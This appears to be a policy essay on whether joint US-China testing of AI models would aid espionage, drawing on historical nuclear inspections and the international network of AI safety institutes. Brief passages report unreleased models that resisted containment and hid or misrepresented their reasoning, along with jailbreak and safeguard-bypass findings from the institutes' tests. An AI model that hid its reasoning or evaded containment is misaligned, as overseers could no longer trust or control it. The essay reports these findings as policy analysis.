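The Ding case also shows that recruitment and theft can overlap. Prosecutors said Ding began copying documents while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. In 2023 he founded his own company in China to train large models, and he applied to a Chinese government-sponsored talent programme, Business Today (2026) reports. A company can legally gain much of the same know-how by hiring an experienced engineer who brings no documents. Beijing's travel controls on its own AI staff suggest that it takes this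 channel seriously.

China could not have obtained the data-centre designs Ding took from a joint test, because querying a model does not reveal them. A joint test could show how well a particular model can hack, which his documents would not have shown. An insider could also report on a model's hacking ability, but would usually know only what came up at work, while testers can measure whatever they choose.

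### Testing a released model

For spying on a released model, a paid account used through a relay is more useful than an official joint test. Suppose a Chinese institute wants to know how well a publicly available American model can find software flaws. In a joint test, it would send questions from an account in its own name, and the developer would record every one. Through a relay, it could send the same questions and get the same answers without revealing its interest.

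In an official test, the developer might also raise the usage limits, explain a strange result, or confirm that an answer was typical. This help would save the testers time, but little of it would tell them something they could not have worked out themselves.

The argument weakens if the developer releases only part of what a model can do. In September OpenAI said that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). A foreign institute that tested the full version would see more than a customer would. Even then, the headline results may already be public, which would leave only the transcripts secret. CAISI, for example, measured GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards off and published the scores.

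### Testing an unreleased model

A rival cannot open an account to use an unreleased model. It has to rely on what the developer publishes, what employees tell reporters, and public feats such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician obtained with an unreleased version of Claude. From these the rival knows that the model is extremely good at mathematics. It does not know whether the same model can break into a power company's network, how often it succeeds, or which instructions make it misbehave, all of which a week of testing could reveal.

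*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, said in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and some people inside and outside the companies want to keep future models for internal use only. If that happens, a paid account will show a rival less and less of what American developers can do, and a joint test will add more to what the rival already knows.

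A rival also has most reason to worry about these same models. According to Mills, they have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Chinese and American officials would want to know about such a danger in each other's models. But a test that measured the danger properly would also expose the model's weaknesses. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for its own coding, so a hidden instruction that could hijack such a model might give a hacker a way into the company.

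### How long the information stays useful

Test results lose value as other channels catch up. If $K_{\text{with}}(t)$ is what a rival knows at time $t$ after a test, and $K_{\text{without}}(t)$ is what it would have known anyway, the total advantage is

$$M=\int_0^T\left[K_{\text{with}}(t)-K_{\text{without}}(t)\right]dt$$

where $T$ is the time at which the other channels have caught up. If the gap stays at a constant size $d$ until then, $M=d\times T$. When testers see a model three weeks before its release, $T$ is about three weeks for anything that a customer can then measure. If the developer never releases the model, the rival has to wait until someone else builds an equally capable one, or until a spy succeeds.

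Estimates of that wait usually compare the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior official at Britain's AI Security Institute, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In the institute's own hacking tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (UK AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

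Newer estimates differ on whether the gap is still closing. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber skills (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The most recent estimate, from 3 December, is 93 days. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took to match a closed model on public sale. He used a general index, however, and Chinese models trail by more in skills such as hacking, which dangerous-capability tests concentrate on. The gap may also grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

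These figures are measured from the day a closed model becomes public, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If internal models are three months ahead of public ones, which is only a guess, a rival would need about six months to match an internal model by Raschka's figure and nine or ten by Epoch AI's. Results from testing a model that is never released could therefore stay useful roughly 9 to 14 times as long as results from a test three weeks before release.

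Mythos Preview first completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network, in April. By 23 July, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had also completed it, in one of ten attempts. If a rival had learned in a secret test in April that such an attack was possible, it would have had that knowledge for about three months before Kimi K3 demonstrated it.

Some findings stay useful for longer. Building a Chinese model with the same score does not reveal which tricks fool an American one, and those tricks work until the developer blocks them or stops using the model. Better testing methods may remain useful even after that.

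### What the inviting state gets back

A state that invites foreign testers will want something in return, and what each side learns depends on which models the other offers. If both offer models already on sale, neither learns much. If the United States offers an unreleased model and China offers an open-weight one, China could learn a great deal and the United States almost nothing, because CAISI can already download the Chinese model. An exchange of unreleased models would be less lopsided. China's progress is one of the biggest unknowns in AI security, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and CAISI can measure only the models Chinese developers have already released.

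Chow reports that former American officials such as Jeannette Chu value talks for the same kind of insight, which Chu called a matter of "self-preservation". A joint test would give firmer information than a conversation. But Chu's reasoning applies equally to Beijing, and a Chinese security official could quote her remark about exploiting China's vulnerabilities as a reason to refuse joint testing.

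*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, proposes that the two countries share their methods for finding dangers but not their findings. Each side would then gain less intelligence beyond what it already learns, but Washington would also get much less of the insight that Chu wants. Governments therefore have to decide whether they want a joint test mainly to make models safer or also to learn about each other, because trying to learn about each other strengthens the espionage objection.

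In joint testing, foreign testers may find a danger that the developer missed. If they report it, the host benefits even without learning anything about the rival's models.

### Why a small addition can still matter

Critics of joint testing can accept all this and still object that a fact that is worthless alone may be valuable when combined with others. In the Mythos Preview leak, for example, neither the contractor's access nor the details stolen from Mercor seems to have been enough without the other. A host cannot work out precisely how much a test would help its rival, because it does not know what the rival has already collected.

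Official access can also confirm what espionage only suggests. Suppose a rival thinks it equally likely that an unreleased model completes a certain attack 60 percent of the time or only 10 percent. A human source who is right three times out of four says that the model is strong, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. Now suppose that testers run the attack ten times and see six successes. The odds become

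$$\frac{0.6^6\times 0.4^4}{0.1^6\times 0.9^4}\approx 1{,}800\ \text{to}\ 1$$

before even counting the source. A government might not rebuild its network defences or start a costly programme on the strength of a rumour, but it might do so on a result like this.

Joint testing confirms a model's strengths much better than its weaknesses, because a dishonest host can weaken a model far more easily than strengthen it. Ten failures may therefore not be convincing evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though six successes would be convincing evidence that it has one.

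The objection is much weaker for models on sale than for unreleased models and full transcripts, where the rival has few other sources and a single detail may answer an open question. Applied strictly, it would also rule out publishing any test results, yet the British and American institutes regularly publish scores from which Beijing can learn how well American models hack. Both governments evidently think some disclosures are worth the risk, even though they cannot know what else a rival has.

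## Have earlier inspections and joint experiments been used for spying?

Inspections and joint experiments have sometimes been used for spying. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. But when American and Soviet scientists prepared to measure each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, the only breach reported before the first explosion was by three Americans who had packed some tools, wire, soil and rock. In other cases, the visitors learned a great deal, but mostly what their hosts chose to show them.

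### Why inspections threaten the state that allows them

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though both would save money, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side in a conflict. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why these agreements are rare, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look anywhere.

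In their model, state B can secretly try to build a weapon and state A tries to catch it. A deal has to meet two conditions. The first is that B must expect to lose by cheating:

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\ \ge\ \delta\lambda\,(W_B-V)-k$$

The left side is B's expected loss. $S$ is what a deal saves the two sides, so it is the most A can offer B as a reward for honesty. B loses the reward if its weapon succeeds (probability $\lambda$ per year), since A then finds out, or if the attempt fails and A detects it (probability $\tau$). The right side is B's expected gain. $W_B$ is what B would get from a conflict once it had the weapon, $V$ is what it gets if the deal collapses before then, and $k$ is the cost of a year's work. Both sides value next year at a fraction $\delta$ of this year.

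The second condition is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack B, or start an arms race, than keep the deal:

$$1+\delta W_A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_B+(1-\lambda)V]\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

$W_A$ is what A would get from a conflict after inspecting B. The left side adds what A could get by exploiting the inspections to what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. A deal must give each side at least its own amount, so the sum cannot exceed the right side, which is the total value they are dividing.

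Suppose, as an invented example, that the disputed goods are worth 1 a year and $\delta$ is 0.9, so the total is 10. A conflict today would give A 5.5 and B 4 and destroy the other 0.5, which a deal would save. By spending 0.2 a year, B gets a one-in-ten chance of a weapon that would let it get 9 from a conflict. The first condition then requires A to have at least a 51 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt, or slightly more if the inspections weaken B. The second requires $W_A$ to be at most 5.72.

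| Monitoring | Chance of detection | A's value from a conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 5.5 | No deal, because cheating pays |
| Inspectors at agreed sites | 70% | 5.6 | A deal is possible |
| Inspectors anywhere | 95% | 6.0 | No deal, because A learns too much |

If inspections revealed nothing else of military use, the two sides could always find a workable deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The main obstacle to a deal is therefore the other secrets kept near what inspectors need to see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without permission. They failed to limit land and air forces, partly because Britain refused inspections that would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". China may have a similar reason to avoid an accurate test of its AI models.

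The model would apply directly to joint tests used to enforce an agreement between two states to limit their AI systems. It fits less well when tests only look for dangers, because there is no cheating to detect and less openness is needed. The model also assumes that each side knows how much the inspections would hurt the other, which was not true in Iraq.

### What Moscow feared in the 1950s

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet government refused, saying the flights would be used for spying. It raised the same objection in the talks on banning nuclear tests. The United States wanted inspectors to visit places where instruments had recorded a tremor that might be an earthquake or an explosion. Soviet negotiators insisted that such visits be voluntary, because compulsory ones would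 let foreigners gather information unrelated to the ban.

American documents suggest that it was reasonable to fear inspections would be used for spying. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 estimate in which the CIA treated inspections as a source of intelligence and noted that limiting them would reduce what the United States learned. The CIA also expected each side to pick up "collateral" information, such as the quality of the other's weapons and the state of its economy. But it feared that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspections of atomic research. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own territory, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad.

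The Soviet Union objected to some inspections, but in 1959 it accepted them in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its military secrets. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to check them. The disputed inspections never took place, so nobody knows how much spying they would have involved.

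### A missile factory and two nuclear explosions

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were hard to track by satellite because they travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar.

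American negotiators then proposed letting inspectors into only one production facility. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the facility was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Later work on "information barriers" for inspecting warheads uses the same idea. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments decided they would learn enough and reveal little.

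The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went further by putting each side's weapons scientists on the other's nuclear test site. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Soviet experts wanted to use distant seismographs. The Americans said seismographs could be wrong by as much as 100 percent, and preferred a cable in a hole about 30 feet from the bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*. The explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and scientists can work out the size of the blast from how fast the cable shortens.

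Moscow agreed to consider the cable if it did not reveal how the bomb worked. The two sides then planned one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, and each team brought its own instruments to both, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. Each side also gave the other rock cores from its test site and data on five of its past explosions. American officials had never before seen Soviet figures for the size of a test.

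The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union guarded against spying when Soviet scientists attended a nuclear test in Nevada. The rules filled 105 pages. In Nevada, Americans could not enter the fenced Soviet camp without an invitation, and signs along the cables to the bomb warned that guards could use deadly force. The 45 Soviet visitors had to stay in the small base town while the United States carried out six other tests. Each side could search the other's luggage without restriction.

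In July 1988, Soviet inspectors searching crates at Semipalatinsk found tools, wire, soil and rock that an American official and two contractors had packed among their belongings. American officials called it a misunderstanding. Rock from a test site is useful to intelligence analysts because the ground affects how strongly an explosion registers on distant seismographs. But the Americans had already officially received rock cores, so the extra samples probably added little. Washington did not let the three men return, and the experiment continued.

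The treaty came into force in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists (Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*). These contacts grew into a decade of joint work on securing Russian nuclear material, though they might also worry a counterintelligence officer.

### The inspections in Iraq

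After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. UNSCOM needed wide access because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors learned the truth only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

At the same time, the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. Inspectors could hardly check the palaces or the office without learning something that might help to kill him.

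Recordings of Saddam's meetings show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or the security office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some of their own analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself. The United States invaded in 2003 to end Iraq's weapons programmes, which Iraq had suspended by 1996.

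Historians disagree about why Saddam was so uncooperative. The usual explanation is that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, but Koblentz found no evidence for this and a good deal against it. Other scholars think no inspection could have proved that Iraq had none. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site, at a small fraction of the cost of the war. Still, spying was probably not the only cause of the failure, since Iraq's earlier lies had given the world good reason to doubt its word.

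UNSCOM was supposed to act for the UN, not the United States, so its history is also a warning that a neutral host can protect a state only if that state's rivals cannot infiltrate the host.

### American visitors at China's nuclear test site

American intelligence also learned a lot from scientific exchanges with China, mostly with the Chinese hosts' knowledge. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is an insider's account. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997, so he has a reason to defend the exchanges, but he also reports details that embarrass the American side.

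In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and, with permission, took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. In 1990 five more Americans came. Three of them worked in or with foreign intelligence, and their hosts knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. When Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the US Department of Energy refused.

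In October 1994 Hecker took a team to the headquarters of China's weapons programme, where it learned more than the United States "had ever been given". But China also exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week, and Hecker did not know about it at the time.

Hecker thinks the Chinese scientists were more interested in learning how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets, because knowledge of how to do research stays useful much longer. They could learn much of this on ordinary visits, without stealing anything.

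The US government worried about espionage and kept the official programme that followed narrow. Six government bodies supervised the programme, which covered subjects such as protecting nuclear material and controlling exports. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides showed officials in Beijing how to combine locks, sensors and accounting methods to guard nuclear material.

### The Cox Report

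The programme ended in 1999 because China was accused of theft. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American warhead. A House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American warheads, and the laboratories came under suspicion.

A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, which had probably sped up its work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts with China before giving them up. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions.

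The theft seems to have been real, but nobody has shown that it happened through the exchanges. The joint projects began two years after the informant handed over his evidence, so they cannot have been its source, though earlier visits could have been. The main suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. He pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Hecker considers Lee's security violations very serious but says the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos remain unproven.

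China broke off contact with the laboratories. In 2004 its weapons scientists were willing to resume, but a senior general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The Cox Report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists by leading many people in China to believe they had merely copied American work.

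The United States and China continued to cooperate on civilian nuclear security. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, they improved the protection of 11 facilities with radioactive material. But the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons programme, while Chinese and Russian weapons institutes kept working together. Official American-Chinese work on nuclear security has since stalled too, according to NTI (2026), though experts from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026.

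### Banning cooperation, or sharing only safety

American law treats space research even more cautiously. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in NASA's annual funding law, has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work meets certain conditions. One condition is that the work poses no risk of passing on information that matters to national or economic security. NASA can still join multilateral projects that include China.

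The rule blocks most joint projects, which prevents spying through them. It did not stop China from building its own space station, though nobody knows how much faster China would have progressed with NASA's help.

A state can also share only the technology that makes a rival's weapons safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of nuclear safety technology, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether this works depends largely on how complicated the technology is. A state can pass on a simple safety device by explaining the general idea, which reveals little about its own weapons. For a complex system, engineers have to share details and practical know-how over a long period, which works only if the two scientific communities already trust each other.

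The United States has both shared and withheld information about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know the basic idea. When Chinese specialists at Lop Nur asked Agnew for help with such locks, the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. By 1994, Hecker's laboratory suspected that China might have received help from Russia instead. If so, the refusal did not keep the technology from China, and the United States lost a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

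By Ding's reasoning, American and Chinese AI developers could share the general idea of a safeguard fairly easily, but they would need much closer contact to help each other install and test one in a particular model.

### What the successful arrangements had in common

The INF inspections and the 1988 experiment each used an agreed instrument to answer a narrow question. The sensor showed whether a missile was banned, and the cable measured the size of an explosion. In Iraq, inspectors had to find out whether an entire state was hiding something, which gave them a reason to look almost anywhere.

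Written rules also helped the two sides deal with a breach. The agreement allowed Soviet officials to search the American crates, and removing three people was enough to settle the matter.

The superpowers' visits were reciprocal, so each had something to lose by abusing its access. The other could do the same or end the visits. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States and could respond only by obstructing those working in Iraq. The exchanges with China were partly reciprocal, but the United States refused to show Chinese scientists the Nevada site, and they noticed the imbalance.

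These few cases cannot show how much the rules mattered compared with the politics. Gorbachev wanted better relations in 1988, whereas the United States, the inspectors' most powerful backer, was trying to overthrow Saddam. No set of rules would have made inspections safe for him under those conditions. The programme with China was tightly supervised and still collapsed over a theft that nobody has traced to it, so careful rules may not be enough. A joint AI test could end the same way if the United States accused China of stealing a model by some other route.

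### Where AI is different

A spy who steals a warhead design still needs nuclear material, factories and, usually, explosive tests to make use of it. A stolen copy of an AI model's weights is identical to the original, and the thief needs only suitable computers to run it. One serious breach could therefore do much more damage than the rocks from Semipalatinsk, and expelling the culprits would not undo it.

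An explosion is also easier to measure honestly than an AI model's abilities. The chief American negotiator in 1988 said that the cable left little opportunity to conceal the size of a blast. A dishonest host can weaken an AI model before the test, and no single number measures all of a model's dangerous abilities. Testers therefore have reason to ask for broader access, much as the inspectors in Iraq did.

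The superpowers were also more evenly matched than the United States and China were. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests when it stopped in 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, and Hecker expected China to learn more from cooperation than the United States would. China would likely also learn more from a joint test of closed models as long as American developers lead, so equal access would probably carry more risk for the United States.

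The 1988 experiment took about two years to arrange after the first expert meeting in Geneva. AI models discussed at a similar meeting would be obsolete two years later, so governments would need standing rules that they could apply to each new model.

Finally, the governments owned the bombs and the test sites, so they could decide whom to admit and keep their promises without a company's consent. Private companies own the leading American models, so Washington cannot offer Beijing a test of one unless the developer agrees or the law compels it. The developer would bear much of the loss if the testers copied its work. It would also want to keep its secrets from other American companies, a concern that did not arise at Semipalatinsk.

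## Why was China left out of the network of safety institutes?

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to develop shared ways of testing AI models. China has never been a member, and no member seems to have publicly explained why. Officials' statements point mainly to a preference for working with allies. Fear of espionage may have contributed, but the evidence is indirect.

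### The summit at Bletchley Park

The question of including China first came up before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain initially described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets, but then invited China. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*).

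Britain invited China to Rishi Sunak's AI summit even though Chinese spying was in the news at the time. AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* mentions the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. Prosecutors later dropped charges against two people, as a letter from the House of Commons (2025) records.

Liz Truss, the former prime minister and the best-known critic of the invitation, objected mainly on other grounds. She said China used technology to oppress millions of people and could not be expected to keep to anything agreed at the summit (HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*). She also stressed the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Some American officials reportedly opposed China's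 inclusion too, but Elmgren and Guest do not give their reasons in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*.

At the UK AI Safety Summit, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the stage with US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo at the opening session (Henshall 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a discussion of unpredictable advances in AI. In his closing remarks, he said that every country should have something like a safety institute and that the institutes should form a network (ITPro, *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*). China also signed the summit's declaration, which promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network.

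Chinese officials attended both days of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, but Britain did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks, the South China Morning Post reported. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a smaller meeting that produced an agreement on testing AI models. China attended that meeting, though Britain did not publicise this. China did not back the agreement, and its technology ministry declined to say why. The day before, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said that China's presence might not be appropriate in some sessions where like-minded countries were working together. Britain may therefore have preferred to plan the testing with its partners, even though it let China attend the meeting.

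### Seoul and San Francisco

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to create a network of institutes that would share research, including details of the models they had studied. China took part in the wider summit, and the Chinese company Zhipu signed safety commitments, but no Chinese representative joined the online meeting where leaders announced the network (Landi (2024), in *Safety institutes to form ‘international network’ to boost AI research and tests*). The leaders' statement described a network "among key partners". It is unclear whether anyone asked China to sign it.

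The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They planned to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to engage countries "in all regions of the world", according to the founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

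The organisers did not invite the Chinese government. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that Raimondo had said in September that officials were still working out which scientists might come, and that individual Chinese experts did join some of the meetings. The organisers evidently did not think every technical conversation with Chinese experts was too risky.

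The American institute, which chaired the network, was also taking on more sensitive work. TIME reported that just before the meeting, the institute announced a taskforce with the Defense Department and other agencies to test AI for nuclear, biological and cyber dangers. Its officials therefore had secrets to protect, even if the network's own work involved few.

### What could China have learned from the Llama test?

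The network's first joint exercise involved almost no secrets. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used public benchmarks to test Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They mainly wanted to find out whether three teams running the same test would get the same result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their results differed.

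| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

To explain the gap in mathematics, the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of space to reason. The gap in reading comprehension came largely from prompting, as the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions.

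The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba.

A Chinese participant could not have stolen the model, because Meta had already published the weights. The questions were public too, and the network published the scores. The participant might have seen some unpublished code and the prompts the American team used to get its higher reading score. But the members thought the reading test was probably too easy for the best models, and any capable developer could have written similar prompts.

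The teams' experts also met every week, which might have helped a spy find people to recruit. But the Chinese experts who came to San Francisco could meet some of the same people.

Espionage is therefore a weak reason for excluding China from this particular exercise. It is a better reason for refusing China membership if officials were thinking about later work. The members planned to share results from their own domestic tests. That same week, the American and British institutes released early findings from their test of an unreleased version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose safeguards they could "routinely" get around. As a member, China could have asked to join more sensitive work, and refusing that request might have been more awkward than keeping China out from the start.

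### The later exercises

In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. It used two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another model judged the answers, and people checked its judgements.

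Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and attempts to trick the models worked best. In several languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

Australia's institute ran an extra test in Mandarin, and Canada's analysed the answers in Cantonese. Most languages in the exercise had only a few reviewers, and a Chinese institute could have supplied many more native speakers. China could still use the results because the network published the test questions online.

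The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of personal information, and Britain led the work on hacking. For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested one closed and one open-weight model. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not name them. The agents used simulated tools, so a successful fraud harmed nobody. Of the 158 tasks, 148 came from public collections, and Kenya wrote the other 10.

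This exercise gave members somewhat more reason to worry about a Chinese participant, since it covered hacking and included a closed model. But members did not need direct access to the models to take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined each institute's role in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. It found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. They mostly translated prompts, judged answers or wrote tasks.

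A Chinese institute could have done the same without an account on anyone's system. Its staff would still have read some of the closed model's answers, but too few to be of much use for copying it.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, so the wish to keep secrets from China cannot be the only limit on American participation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no later published exercise.

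### China creates a counterpart

China had no national safety institute when the network first met, but several Chinese experts wanted one. In July 2024 Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly called for an institute that could join the network. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local body, and the two bodies seemed to be competing for national status.

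Elmgren and Guest also thought that Chinese officials might fear the embarrassment of copying a Western idea to join a Western-led group, only for its members to turn China down. This fear may have helped delay the creation of a Chinese institute, and not having one made China easier to exclude.

CnAISDA, a coalition of Chinese research bodies, launched in Paris in February 2025, alongside the AI summit there. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it as China's equivalent of other countries' safety institutes. Its launch document proposed that institutes around the world discuss common risks and share best methods, with the United Nations as the central forum.

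CnAISDA gave foreign governments someone to contact, but Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. Another, a research centre under the industry ministry, has a branch that offers testing services to the military industry. An American security official could object to either member even without evidence that CnAISDA itself was involved in spying.

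### A new name, but the same members

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

The network still had its original ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then it had also finished its first guide to good testing practice, which anyone can read.

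India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, has not joined the network either. The network may simply have been slow to expand, so China's continued absence does not by itself prove a decision to keep it out.

### Which explanation fits best?

The lack of a Chinese institute was an obstacle in 2024, but probably not the decisive one. The organisers invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institutes either, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. If the members had wanted China in the network, they could have let an existing research body represent it, just as they let the AI Office, which is mainly a regulator, represent the European Union.

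Officials' statements give more support to alliance politics as the reason. In 2023 Dowden suggested that China might not belong in sessions where "like-minded countries" were working together. The Seoul statement referred to "key partners". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was worried about who would set the standards for AI, and said in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road".

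The US government has since been more explicit. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) stated that American participation was meant to promote American values and "counter authoritarian influence". China could hardly join on those terms. But a different administration helped found the network, so the statement is better evidence of why China remains outside than of why it was left out at the start.

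None of these statements mentions spying. The case that fear of espionage kept China out is circumstantial. The American institute was working with defence agencies, the network planned to share test results, and the two countries already distrusted each other. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers were wary of technical cooperation because it might improve China's military capabilities. That could happen without spying, because Chinese experts could learn useful methods by taking part as agreed.

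The political and security explanations overlap. Governments share secrets with allies because they trust them, so an official who says "like-minded" may also mean "unlikely to spy on us". A private memo about the 2024 invitations could still show that counterintelligence advice was decisive.

If espionage was the main concern, some members were less worried about it than others. Britain's institute met the Beijing institute in October 2024, a month before the San Francisco meeting, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming. Elmgren and Guest thought the United States was more likely than Britain to block Chinese membership.

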